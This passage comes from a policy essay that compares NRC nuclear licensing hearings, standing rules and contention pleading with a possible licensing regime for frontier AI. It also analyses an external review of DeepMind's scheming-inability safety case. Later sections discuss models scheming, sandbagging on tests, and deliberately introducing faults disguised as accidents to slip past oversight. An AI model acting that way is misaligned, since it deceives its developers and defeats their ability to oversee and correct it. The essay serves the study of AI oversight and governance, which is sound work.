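Other reactors ran late in those years for reasons that had little to do with intervenors. Interest rates were high, electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and the accident at Three Mile Island led to new safety requirements for plants already under construction. A hearing held during construction need not delay a plant, but it does if the plant is otherwise ready before the ruling or if builders stop to wait for it. Adding up months of litigation therefore overstates the delay, while counting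 only the time finished plants spent waiting for a decision misses delays by owners who slowed construction because they expected a challenge.

### The recent record

The NRC's March 2026 proposal to speed up hearings gives the best recent figures. Over the previous 20 years, boards granted hearing requests in 60% of the proceedings where someone filed one, but rejected most individual contentions. Opponents nearly always challenged applications for large new reactors, often challenged licence renewals and rarely challenged amendments to reactor licences. Four of the eight combined licences the agency has granted for large reactors involved an evidentiary hearing, in which a board takes testimony on an admitted contention.

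The NRC's analysis doesn't give the number of contentions that intervenors went on to win. Some lost after a full hearing. When Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor called Fermi 3 on Lake Erie, an environmental coalition argued that the company's quality-assurance programme was inadequate, with a nuclear engineer, Arnie Gundersen, as its expert. Beyond Nuclear's *NRC Commissioners deny appeal on QA at Fermi 3* (2014), an account from the losing side, reports that the board found the programme adequate in June 2014 and that all five commissioners rejected the appeal that December. The Byron case was also about quality assurance, but there the contractors had already done the work and NRC inspectors had already found fault with it, whereas at Fermi 3 there was no reactor to inspect.

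San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace was back before a board in 2023, contesting PG&E's application to store spent fuel at Diablo Canyon for another 40 years. PG&E had applied when it planned to shut both reactors, but six months later California passed a law requiring it to seek to keep them running. The group objected that the application did not account for this change. The board admitted one contention, on whether PG&E had shown that it could pay to run the storage site (NRC, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances*, 2023). The NRC staff had supported a hearing on this point, while PG&E had opposed any hearing.

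Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club did worse at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. They challenged the NRC staff's draft environmental review, partly over the risk that an upstream dam might fail. In January 2025 the board ruled that both groups had standing but rejected all three of their contentions (NRC, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances*, 2025). Challenging a risk analysis takes a detailed technical case, whereas PG&E's change of plan was easy to show from public documents, even though a failed dam is a bigger danger than an out-of-date account of a company's finances. The Oconee board decided only that the groups had not supported their objections well enough to get a hearing, which is weak evidence that the analysis was right.

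The mandatory hearing, which has no opponent, is a useful comparison. In *Recommendations to Improve Nuclear Licensing*, Burdick, Wagner and Gehin (2025) looked at the mandatory hearings held between 2009 and 2023. All three work at Idaho National Laboratory, a government laboratory that develops reactors, and favour faster licensing. The hearings took four to seven months each, and none reached a different conclusion from the staff on whether to license. The three conclude that Congress should abolish these hearings. The staff may have been right every time, but a review may also find little when nobody taking part wants the application to fail.

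### What the $51.7 million counts

The NRC used working hours to estimate that its proposal would save $51.7 million from 2026 to 2030. It assumed that 15 proceedings a year would draw a hearing request. It estimated the average hours each participant spends on a case, including cases where the board turns the challenger away, and multiplied them by an hourly cost.

| Participant | Hours per case, old rules | Hours per case, proposal | Cost per hour | Saving over five years |
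|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 3,925 | 3,300 | $459 | $21.5 million |
| Licensing boards and appeal staff | 4,700 | 3,450 | $158 | $14.8 million |
| NRC technical staff and lawyers | 4,150 | 3,050 | $158 | $13.0 million |
| Petitioners | 1,950 | 1,650 | $296, rising to $328 | $2.7 million |

The NRC subtracted $0.3 million for writing the final rule. On these figures, an average challenged case costs everyone involved about $3.8 million in total, and the proposal would have cut that to about $3.1 million.

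The NRC admits that many of its inputs are guesses. It has no data on what applicants or petitioners spend, so it assumed that applicants put in slightly less time than its own staff, and petitioners half as much as applicants. It also raised the petitioners' hourly cost, because the proposed rule would have made organisations hire lawyers. The $51.7 million figure is for that proposal. The final rule left out both the lawyer requirement and the early arguments on the merits, National Law Review reports. Keeping petitioners at the old hourly cost would add about $4 million to the saving. The effect of dropping the early arguments on hours is harder to estimate.

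The estimate also omits what matters most to the dispute, which is the value of exposing a defect at a hearing and the value of getting a reactor running sooner. An earlier start could be worth much more than the legal bill. If a company has borrowed $5 billion at 6% interest for a finished plant, each month of waiting costs it $25 million, about half of what the NRC estimates all parties would save in all cases over five years.

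Burdick and colleagues write that such waiting was possible under the old rules, when a decision could come a year or more after the staff's review. In one case they describe, the staff's first hearing file listed 432 documents, and in another the applicant's first disclosures listed 880. Both sets ran to many thousands of pages. But of the eight large-reactor projects that received combined licences, only Vogtle in Georgia has been completed. The other owners had reasons besides hearings not to build or finish, such as cheap natural gas and construction costs. A slow hearing for a plant that is never built wastes legal fees but doesn't leave a finished reactor idle.

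### Why the cases can't settle it

An applicant that expects a hostile expert to read its safety report has a reason to check it more carefully before filing. If the checking works, the hearing turns up no errors and looks like a waste of money, even though the prospect of it made the plant safer. Nobody knows how often this happens, because companies have little reason to announce mistakes they corrected in a draft.

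Some fixes come later, after a board has admitted a contention. The NRC notes that in some cases the parties resolve every admitted contention before an evidentiary hearing. It expects to grant hearing requests in nine cases a year and to hold evidentiary hearings in five. In some of the other four, the applicant may well have changed its plans or redone an analysis, while in others the intervenor may have lost a motion. A count of decisions won by intervenors would include none of these four cases.

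Contested plants are also not a random sample. Opponents concentrate on large new reactors, which would probably have more problems than a routine amendment even if nobody objected. Byron, Comanche Peak, Diablo Canyon and Shoreham are even less typical, because people remember them for what went badly wrong.

A better test would track the written questions that NRC staff send to applicants. If staff began asking about a subject only after an intervenor had raised it, that would suggest intervenors add something, regardless of who won. The NRC publishes much of this correspondence, so a patient researcher could probably run the test.

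Until someone does, it seems too strong to claim that hearings regularly catch what the staff miss. Of the 1980s cases here, only Comanche Peak comes close to being an example, and it depended on two engineers from inside the project. Byron counts against the opposite claim, that hearings add nothing because the staff review everything. The staff there knew of the problem and still argued against hearing evidence on it.

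### What the record predicts for AI

In an AI hearing, the defect might lie in how a company tests its models. Developers rely on employees and contractors to run tests, read transcripts and record failures, much as Edison relied on Hatfield's inspectors. Outsiders see the scores but usually can't see how carefully the testers worked. A board could ask who had read the transcripts, how hard the testers had tried to elicit dangerous behaviour from the model, and whether they had left out any runs. Judging by Byron, a hearing would do the most good by examining these practices. A developer that couldn't answer would fail to meet its burden of proof, even if nobody had proved the model dangerous.

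But intervenors did better when an inspector or insider had already examined the plant. Those at Byron had an inspection report to build on, and those at Comanche Peak had the two engineers. No public inspector writes reports on American AI developers, so a right to a hearing might produce little unless embedded evaluators could publish their findings and employees could testify without losing their jobs.

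An AI hearing would probably also miss an error like the one at Diablo Canyon. A developer might test one version of a model and release another, or use a scoring script that counts crashed runs as safe refusals. Neither mistake would be visible in the safety case, so someone with access to the raw files would have to notice it.

Outsiders have a better chance of finding defects in a model's behaviour. Intervenors could not test how Diablo Canyon would withstand an earthquake, but a critic who can use a model can try to defeat its safeguards and show the board the output. Intervenors might then discover more for themselves than they did in nuclear cases. The developer could block that prompt the next day and say the problem was gone, and the board would have to decide whether the developer had fixed the weakness or only one example of it. Edison's reinspection raised a similar question, because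 it rechecked only some of the old work to support a conclusion about the rest. Critics could not test a model that the developer uses only internally unless the board gave them access.

Legal costs are a weak objection to hearings on AI safety. At the NRC's average, a case costs all parties combined about $3.8 million, which is small next to the cost of training a frontier model, although a delayed release could cost far more. In the United States, a challenger would often be the first to test a frontier developer's safety argument, apart from the developer and anyone it had invited in. The best argument against nuclear hearings, that government engineers have already reviewed the application, therefore doesn't carry over to AI.

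## Who may bring a challenge

Rockford is about seventeen miles from the Byron plant, and under NRC practice, living that close to a reactor is normally enough to establish standing. An AI hearing would need another way to decide who may take part, since a frontier model could hurt people anywhere.

### How the NRC decides

NRC boards decide who may bring a challenge using a test borrowed from the federal courts. A challenger must show a concrete harm, actual or threatened, to them in particular (injury), that the harm would come from the decision they are contesting (causation), and that a ruling in their favour would probably prevent or reduce it (redress). For a dairy farmer ten miles from a proposed reactor, the injury is the risk that an accident would contaminate the milk. The licence would cause that risk by letting the reactor run, and the board could redress it by refusing the licence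 or adding a condition.

The agency's regulations don't spell out this test. eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability* requires petitioners to give their name and address, their right under the Atomic Energy Act to become a party, their property, financial or other interest, and the effect a decision might have on it. The board must then decide for itself whether they have standing, even if nobody disputes it. In the 2023 Diablo Canyon case, PG&E accepted that San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace had standing, but the board still had to rule on the point. According to the NRC's published decision, the burden is on the petitioner, though boards read a petition in the petitioner's favour.

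Licensing boards presume that people who live or regularly spend time within about 50 miles of a power reactor have standing to contest its construction permit or operating licence. The distance matches the zone in which the NRC plans for contaminated food and water after an accident. Without the presumption, a nearby farmer would have to show at the outset how radiation could escape and reach the farm, which may be what the hearing is meant to decide.

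Roughly 17 million people lived within 50 miles of Indian Point, north of New York City, and each could have relied on the presumption even though they all shared much the same risk.

Living nearby counts for less in cases about nuclear materials, such as the spent fuel at Diablo Canyon, where boards use a "proximity-plus" test. Living nearby is enough only if the licence involves a significant source of radiation that could obviously cause harm beyond the site. Otherwise the neighbour has to prove injury, causation and redress in the ordinary way.

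An organisation can bring a challenge based on a member's standing. It must name at least one member who has standing and has authorised it to act. The interests it wants to protect must fit its purpose, and the case must not require members to take part individually. A national environmental group can therefore contest a reactor hundreds of miles from its headquarters.

States, local governments and federally recognised tribes don't have to demonstrate standing if the reactor is within their boundaries. They still need an admissible contention, and each must choose a single representative, although a state can send both its governor and another official if its constitution lets both speak for it. A neighbouring state has to show standing like anyone else.

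Under the code, boards have also been able to admit people who lack standing, a practice called discretionary intervention. The main argument for admitting them is that they would help develop a sound record. The board weighs this against whether existing parties already represent the same interest, and whether admitting them would broaden the issues or cause delay. It can admit people this way only after somebody else has established standing and had a contention admitted.

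In March 2026 the NRC proposed to abolish discretionary intervention. Orrick reports three reasons: boards have rarely granted such requests, considering them uses resources without changing outcomes, and the Atomic Energy Act doesn't require the NRC to allow them. According to the National Law Review (2026) summary of the November rule, the standing requirements have not changed and the agency dropped two proposals. This proposal is not one of the two, which suggests that it survived, but the summary doesn't mention discretionary intervention.

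### What party status is worth

The Supreme Court made party status more valuable in *NRC v. Texas*, decided on 18 June 2025. The NRC had licensed Interim Storage Partners to store spent fuel for 40 years at a private site in Andrews County, Texas. The state and Fasken, the oil and gas company that the NRC had refused to admit as an intervenor, challenged the licence in court, arguing that federal law restricts this kind of storage to reactor sites and federally owned facilities (Goldberg Segalla, 2025).

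Texas had never asked to intervene. According to Hogan Lovells, both challengers argued that they had become parties by commenting on the NRC's draft environmental impact statement. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, had ruled for them on different grounds. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, it held that they could challenge an agency for exceeding its powers even if they were not parties, and that the NRC had no power to license the site.

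The Supreme Court reversed. The Hobbs Act, which governs appeals from NRC licensing orders, lets only an aggrieved "party" go to court. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Texas can’t go to court to block nuclear storage site, justices rule* (2025) quotes Justice Kavanaugh's opinion, which defines a party as the applicant or someone who has successfully intervened. The majority of three conservative and three liberal justices left open whether the NRC could license the site, although Pillsbury thinks their language shows how they would rule. SCOTUSblog's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Fasken Land and Minerals, Ltd* records that twelve days after the ruling, the Court set aside the judgment in a companion case and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider it.

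In dissent, Justice Gorsuch wrote that giving the NRC control over who becomes a party was "letting the fox guard the henhouse", a line quoted in the George Washington Law Review. The criticism fits Fasken better than Texas, because Fasken had tried to become a party and the NRC had refused, a decision other courts had already upheld. The majority repeatedly pointed out that Texas had not tried to become a party under the agency's rules.

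An AI law need not limit appeals to people who were parties before the agency. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on federal agencies, allows suits by people "adversely affected or aggrieved" by a decision, whether or not they were parties. If Congress instead used the Hobbs Act's wording, which limits appeals to parties, the rules on intervention would also determine which safety determinations a court could review.

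### A model has no neighbours

Suppose Congress required federal approval for frontier models and copied the NRC's rules on standing. A resident of Denver fears that a new model will help someone make a biological weapon. The resident lives no closer to the model than anyone else with an internet connection, so the developer would call the objection a generalised grievance, meaning a complaint shared with the whole public, such as a wish to see the government obey the law. Courts normally refuse to hear such complaints.

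Not every widely shared fear about AI is a generalized grievance. Someone who objects only that a developer broke a rule has lost nothing personally, but someone who might die in a pandemic faces a personal harm, even if everyone else faces it too. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court accepted that a widely shared harm can support standing if it is concrete enough. The millions of people who lived around the Indian Point nuclear plant similarly each faced a personal risk that they shared with many others.

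The small size of the risk to each person is a harder obstacle. Suppose an event would kill exactly 1,000 people, all of them Americans and each American equally at risk. If its yearly chance were at Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of one in ten million, it would add about one in 3.4 trillion to each American's yearly risk of death. A court would almost certainly call that too small. But the Denver resident's whole objection may be that the developer's estimate of the chance or the death toll is wrong. If the real yearly chance were 1% and a million people would die, the added risk would be about one in 34,000.

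The board would then have to answer much of the safety question to decide whether the resident could raise it. The 50-mile presumption avoids this problem for reactors. An AI law could include its own presumption, for example that any resident of the United States has standing to contest a finding about weapons capable of mass killing. The presumption would have to depend on the kind of harm, since there is no distance to measure.

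Large organisations have also sought standing by adding up small risks across their members. In 2006 the Natural Resources Defense Council challenged a rule that allowed some continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The rule added perhaps 1 in 200,000 to each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer. The federal appeals court in Washington granted standing because two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would be expected to get the disease. Three years later, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, the Supreme Court refused to let a group rely on the statistical likelihood that some unnamed member would suffer harm. The argument also suits cancers that occur at a steady rate better than a rare catastrophe, which would harm no members in most years but might harm all of them in a bad one.

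These court precedents would not bind an agency. The Constitution limits who can sue in federal court, but Congress can let people take part in an agency's hearing without showing an injury. An AI statute could therefore admit the Denver resident to the hearing, though the resident might be unable to appeal to a federal court afterwards.

### Three challengers with better claims, or better evidence

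Hugging Face could show an injury more easily, because an agent built on OpenAI's models has already broken into its systems. But a licensing hearing is about what a model may do next, and federal courts don't treat a past injury as sufficient when someone asks them to prevent a future one. The company would have to show that the new model might well attack it too. It would have a better chance if the threat came from the developer's own agents. If the threat came from criminals using a released model, the harm would depend on strangers' choices, so causation would be harder to prove.

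Under NRC practice, a party with standing may raise any contention that would relieve its injury if it won. A hacked company could therefore argue that a model's biological safeguards are too weak, because denying approval on that ground would also stop the model from attacking its computers. But the company might not make that argument, because its main interest is its own security and it could settle with the developer for money or better protection. The group at Comanche Peak also settled, though only after the utility had re-examined the plant's pipe supports.

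A state attorney general would be less likely to drop the public's concerns in a private settlement. The NRC gives automatic standing to the state where the facility is located, but it is unclear what would count as the facility for an AI model. If it is the developer's headquarters, California would get automatic standing in cases about OpenAI and Anthropic, while Ohio would have to prove an injury. If it is the data centre, the developer could partly choose which state gets automatic standing by choosing where to run the model. It would be more sensible to admit every state in which people can use the model. That would mean at most 50 representatives, one per state, and states can act together, as eleven attorneys general did when they filed joint comments on the NRC's construction proposal.

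States also have a helpful precedent in court. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases, partly because the state was losing its own coastline. A state generally can't sue the federal government simply to protect its citizens, so an attorney general would do better to claim harm to the state's own hospitals, benefit systems or police databases. But most attorneys general are elected. Some would pick cases that please voters, and one whose state depends on the AI industry for tax revenue may prefer not to file.

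A safety research group might find a flaw in a safety determination but have no right to raise it. Groups such as METR and Redwood Research have staff rather than a large membership, so they can't easily rely on a member's standing. The Supreme Court also held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation can't gain standing by spending money to study and oppose a decision it dislikes.

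Discretionary intervention would suit such a group, since its expertise would help the board build its record. The NRC's reasons for abolishing discretionary intervention are weaker for AI. Reactors nearly always have neighbours with standing who can hire an expert, so boards seldom need to admit anyone else. In an AI case, the people with the best evidence may often lack standing. An AI version would have to drop the condition that another petitioner be admitted first, or a good objection could fail because no state or injured company had filed one.

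### What the European Union allows

Article 85 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the public body that checks AI products. The complainant doesn't need to have been personally harmed. The authority must take the complaint into account in its monitoring and handle it under its own procedures, but the article gives the complainant no right to a hearing, to see evidence or to get a ruling.

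General-purpose models come under a separate system, in which the European Commission enforces developers' duties through its AI Office. Article 89 gives an express right to complain only to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. Their complaint must set out the facts, identify the provisions involved and explain the suspected breach. These companies know the model well, but they depend on its developer and so may not want to accuse it. A company whose systems the model had broken into would have no right under Article 89 unless it also built products on that model.

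Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts, selected by the Commission, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then demand information, evaluate the model itself, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, but it may also do nothing. The panel can act on diffuse harm because its members need only a reason to suspect a risk. But they are only advisers, so they can't cross-examine the developer or appeal.

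An ordinary complainant would also struggle to take the Commission to court. EU courts generally require people to show that a measure affects them in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. In 2021 the Court of Justice used this rule to reject families' challenge to EU climate law.

### Choosing challengers in advance

In Britain, ministers designate consumer groups, such as Which?, that can file a "super-complaint" about a market, and the regulator must publish a reasoned response within 90 days. An AI law could similarly accredit research and civil-society groups and give them full party status. Boards would then hear from competent challengers without having to examine claims of injury. But whoever grants accreditation can withhold it from the most troublesome critics, and Gorsuch raises a similar objection about the NRC. Published criteria and a right to appeal a refusal would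 help. The criteria would need to cover financial ties as well as expertise, since some of the best-qualified groups also work for developers.

A public advocate would be a government office whose job is to contest determinations. Many American states already have one that argues for consumers when a utility wants to raise its prices. An AI advocate could build expertise from one case to the next, which a resident who appears once cannot do. It would also have to choose its cases, and a government that wanted fast releases could appoint someone who rarely objected. Letting others bring a challenge when the advocate declines a case would limit that risk, however the office is funded.

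Letting only the government bring challenges would be simpler still. Anthropic's draft bill is a strict version of this approach, since only the Department of Commerce could ask a judge to halt a model. The approach would keep the number of cases small and leave the decision to officials who are accountable to voters, at least indirectly. But the nuclear record is evidence against it. Private groups brought the objections at Byron and Comanche Peak, and at Byron the government's own lawyers opposed them. Governments led only one of the 1980s cases, the one at Shoreham.

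Congress could also admit anyone with a good enough objection and control the numbers in other ways. The NRC already requires petitioners who sponsor a contention together to choose one representative for it. If ten thousand people made the same point about a model's cyber safeguards, a board could hear it once. The work would move to the screening stage, where someone would have to read all ten thousand petitions to identify the duplicates.

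All of these schemes except government-only standing share a weakness on appeal. A developer that loses can take the agency to court, because being unable to sell its model is an obvious injury. An accredited group, a public advocate or a resident of Denver may not be able to show one. Courts would then review mistaken refusals far more often than mistaken approvals, and an agency that disliked being reversed would have a reason to approve. The injury requirement is constitutional, so Congress can't remove it by statute, but challengers can partly work around it. A federal court usually needs only one challenger with standing, so a research group could file jointly with a state whose hospitals are at risk, if the state had also been a party to the hearing.

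## Stating a specific challenge

Besides standing, a petitioner needs at least one admissible contention, and NRC boards reject most of the contentions they receive. If an AI law copied this procedure, critics would have to write objections precise enough to pass the same screening, usually using only the developer's public documents. Six reviewers did something close to this in April 2026, when they published a critique of a Google DeepMind safety case after three months of work and very little contact with the company.

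### The tests for a contention

Section 2.309(f)(1) of the NRC's code, which eCFR reproduces, sets the tests for a challenge. Suppose a company wants to build a reactor beside a river, and a resident with standing thinks the company has underestimated the flood risk.

The petition must state a specific issue of law or fact so that the company knows what it has to defend. A petitioner could claim that the highest flood in the safety report is three feet too low, but "the site is dangerous" would be too vague to answer. The petition must also briefly explain the basis for the objection, such as that the company's flood model leaves out a storm the state recorded in 1913.

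The issue must fall within the scope of the proceeding, which the NRC defines when it announces the case. This keeps a hearing on one licence from becoming a debate about nuclear power in general. The issue must also be material, meaning that it bears on a finding the NRC has to make before it grants the licence. If a flood three feet higher would still stay well below the pumps, the resident may be right about the river, but that would not affect the NRC's decision.

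The resident must set out the facts or expert opinions behind the objection, with references to the documents, to show the board that there is evidence worth hearing. The petition must also show a genuine dispute with the applicant by citing the parts of the application it disputes and giving reasons. If the application leaves something out, the petition must identify the gap and explain why the law requires the missing information. This test makes petitioners read the application and removes objections that the applicant has already answered in it.

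The hearing just before a reactor with a combined licence starts up replaces the genuine-dispute test with a different one. By then the NRC has approved the design, and the remaining question is whether the company built what it promised. The petitioner must offer evidence that, if unrebutted, would show that the plant fails one of the licence's acceptance criteria, and must explain what would be unsafe about running the plant anyway.

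The NRC describes the purpose of this stage as finding issues that deserve an "inquiry in depth". The board doesn't yet decide who is right. But the petition has to be complete when the resident files it, because a later reply can't add new documents to support it. In a 2004 case about a uranium enrichment plant, the Commission said its rules require "a level of discipline and preparedness" from petitioners.

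### Missing information, wrong information and settled rules

A contention of omission is a claim that the application leaves out something the law requires, while a contention of adequacy is a claim that it covers the subject incorrectly.

If the safety report contained no flood analysis, the resident could plead an omission without hiring a hydrologist. The company could then file an analysis, which would make the contention moot under NRC case law. A resident who thought the new analysis was poor would have to file another contention, on time and with support. A contention of adequacy takes more work to write, but the company can't dispose of it just by adding a document.

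The NRC's November 2026 rule requires petitioners to say whether they are bringing a safety or an environmental contention and to name the legal requirement behind it. In its March proposal, the NRC argued that unclear petitions waste effort because the applicant, the staff and the board each have to prepare for both kinds. It also said that people sometimes can't tell whether a contention rests on safety law or environmental law. National Law Review reports that the final rule does not raise the basic standard for admission, and The Vanguard USA reports that the agency's general counsel said the same. For a reactor, naming the requirement is seldom hard because the NRC's regulations are long and detailed.

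The NRC proposed, but later dropped, a plan to have both sides argue the merits early in order to shorten the later hearing. The applicant would have had to answer each contention with evidence and sworn statements, and the petitioner would then have had seven days to reply with further evidence. A similar rule might help someone challenging an AI developer, because the developer would have to produce evidence early, but a week is very little time for a volunteer group to answer a company's engineers.

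Under Section 2.335 of the code, an intervenor may not use a licensing hearing to attack an NRC regulation, however well supported the argument is. If the regulations allow a certain dose of radiation, the resident can argue that the plant will exceed it, but not that the limit should be lower. The resident could petition the agency to change the rule, or ask the Commission to waive it on the ground that, because of special circumstances in that case, applying the rule would not serve its purpose.

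The ban saves the parties from arguing the same general question at every plant, but it also keeps some important questions out of hearings. The NRC notes that certifying a reactor design has a similar effect, because later hearings can't reopen the design issues it settled. An AI agency could create the same problem by adopting capability thresholds or a standard set of tests as a regulation. Critics could then argue that a model had crossed a threshold, but not that the threshold was in the wrong place, which is often what they most want to argue.

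### What six reviewers found in DeepMind's safety case

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case in a May 2025 paper on scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming.

The first step of DeepMind's argument is that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. It would have to match the most skilled humans at avoiding detection, which the paper calls stealth, and have at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is running. The second step is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, judging by five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. A critic who showed only that the model was very stealthy would not defeat this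 argument, because the model might still lack situational awareness. But a critic who found a route to severe harm that didn't require both abilities would undermine the first step, however well DeepMind had run its tests.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe their critique in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They read the case separately before discussing it, to avoid groupthink. Their aim was to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach they took from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to counter the confirmation bias of people who write safety cases.

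The reviewers recorded their doubts as defeaters, each attached to the step of the argument it called into question. Several concern the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth. DeepMind argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as skilled as those employees to succeed. The paper describes its support for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI with employees, with no formal threat model or worked example.

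They also offer two counter-examples in which a single change to a powerful system got past the ordinary checks without anyone having to hide it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

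Both examples were accidents, whereas a model that planted such a fault on purpose would have to pass it off as a mistake. That takes some stealth, though perhaps much less than DeepMind assumes. Knight's loss was also below the $1 billion that the reviewers use as a threshold for severe harm. Still, CrowdStrike alone shows that DeepMind should have argued for the premise at more length.

The reviewers also have doubts about the other premise. DeepMind cites two sources as evidence of an expert consensus that severe harm requires basic situational awareness. The reviewers think the sources show only that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters to safety.

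Barrett and colleagues find moderate support for the claim that the model performs poorly on these tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the underlying abilities in real use. The case doesn't rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

They add that human oversight may work less well on AI systems than on employees, because many copies of a model can make the same error at once and can produce more work than people have time to check. Finally, they object to relying only on tests of the model. Aviation and nuclear regulators also examine how an organisation does its work, as the Byron board did when it asked how a contractor had trained its inspectors.

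The reviewers could not assess some important matters:

- They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research.
- They did not know whether "the model" included the tools, memory and other software around it.
- "Internal deployment" might have meant DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search.
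- The paper did not define severe harm, so they chose their own threshold: a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.
- They had no hazard analysis or detailed description of oversight. With so many defeaters unresolved, they did not try to estimate the remaining risk.

They also credit DeepMind with stating its argument unusually clearly, identifying some defeaters itself and releasing its tests. They say the gaps reflect the state of the field. They judged the case by the standard they would apply to a decision to deploy a model, so some of the criticism matters less if DeepMind meant the case only as research.

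DeepMind explained what it meant by its main claim before the review began, and it could comment on a draft near the end. In an NRC case, the applicant can file an answer, the petitioner can reply, and a board must then rule. Barrett and colleagues describe their work as a first response. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing analysis before spending more time on it.

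### One defeater as a contention

A defeater has much of what makes up a contention, since it identifies a step in the argument and gives a reason to doubt it. A safety case's author should resolve every defeater or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and the reviewers fault DeepMind for not doing so even with the defeaters it listed itself. The main difference in a hearing is that the applicant has to address only the contentions that the board admits.

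Suppose Congress had created an agency to license frontier models and copied the NRC's pleading rules, and DeepMind had filed this safety case for permission to use Gemini 2.5 Pro internally. A petitioner with standing could turn the objection about stealth into a contention: "The application does not show that the model is incapable of causing severe harm, because it does not support its premise that a model under ordinary oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans."

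This challenge is specific enough because it disputes one premise and its basis is easy to explain. If the premise is false, the model might cause severe harm even if DeepMind is right about the test results.

It should also fall within the scope of the proceeding, though DeepMind could object that the case is about scheming and CrowdStrike was an accident. The reviewers noticed that the claim in the argument's diagram is broader than the one in the text, namely that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. The petitioner could cite the diagram, but it would be safer to describe a misaligned model that deliberately introduces a similar fault and makes it look like an error.

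The petition would probably have enough support. The CrowdStrike outage is well documented, and one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop Assurance 2.0, the method the team used, so he could give an expert opinion. The petition also raises a genuine dispute, because it can point to the paragraph that compares the model with employees and explain what is wrong with it. The special test for a reactor that is about to start up would not apply. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be a later hearing on whether the finished model met conditions the agency had already set.

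The petitioner would also have to say whether the contention is one of adequacy or omission. The application gives a reason for the premise, though a thin one, so the contention is one of adequacy. The petitioner could instead plead the lack of a formal threat model as an omission, but only if some law required one.

The contention fails on the remaining requirement, materiality. The petitioner must connect the contention to a finding that the agency has to make and, under the new pleading rule, name the legal requirement behind that finding. Creating an agency doesn't establish either the finding or the requirement. If the statute required models to be safe enough for their intended use, the petitioner could cite that, much as nuclear intervenors rely on the adequate protection standard. Congress or the agency would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. DeepMind could also reply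 that a $2 billion outage is not severe harm, since another of its papers defines severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society.

An outside challenger would find little to cite in existing law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But Barrett and colleagues report that DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory and its capability levels for that risk illustrative. It would be hard to show that a weak premise in a research paper broke a commitment worded so tentatively. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under the law, so an outsider could not bring the claim anyway.

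The same problem affects most of the reviewers' other findings. Many concern omissions, such as the missing definition of severe harm, the missing hazard analysis and the lack of clear conditions under which the case expires. Outsiders can plead these most easily because they don't need access to DeepMind's files to see that a public document lacks a definition. But an omission counts only if the law requires what is missing. The reviewers judged the case partly against Claims Argument Evidence, a method for laying out safety arguments, and found many departures from it, but no law requires developers to use it.

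Congress could fix much of this by listing what every safety case must contain, as the NRC does for a reactor's safety report. The list for AI could require a description of the system and its users, a definition of the harm at issue, an account of oversight, and a date or event after which the case is no longer valid. Critics could then cite a missing item even before anyone had agreed on an acceptable level of risk. Developers might fill in every heading with weak analysis, in which case critics would have to bring contentions of adequacy, but they would at least have an analysis to criticise.

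### Specific about evidence that outsiders have not seen

Strict pleading protects an applicant from having to disprove every imaginable fear. Otherwise, a petition claiming that a new model might escape human control would force the developer to defend its whole safety programme without knowing which part the petitioner doubted. Precise objections also help developers that want to improve. DeepMind, for example, can learn from the objection about stealth that it should either write a real threat model or lower the level of stealth that its argument treats as necessary.

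The review is some evidence that outsiders can meet this standard. The team worked from public documents, and in its main objections it identified particular premises and explained what was wrong with them. But it could do this because DeepMind had published a step-by-step argument. Barrett and colleagues say that most public justifications for deploying frontier models provide less. If a developer publishes only a few test scores and a conclusion, critics have no premises to dispute. Strict pleading would then favour the developers that explained least, unless the law specified what they had to publish.

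Developers also have a reason not to list their own doubts. A petitioner could quote the defeaters in DeepMind's paper, and a board would find it hard to dismiss an objection that the applicant had raised itself. The reviewers worry that published criticism could discourage companies from sharing safety cases at all. A legal duty to disclose known defeaters would reduce that risk, though outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a list was complete.

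Some objections depend on facts that only the developer has. A critic can use research on how other models behave to argue that DeepMind has not ruled out sandbagging, but would probably need the test transcripts to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro sandbagged. A critic can also see that the paper doesn't describe its oversight in detail, but can't say which controls are weak. An NRC board would probably reject the more serious charge in each case for lack of support, even if the applicant's files contained the evidence to prove it.

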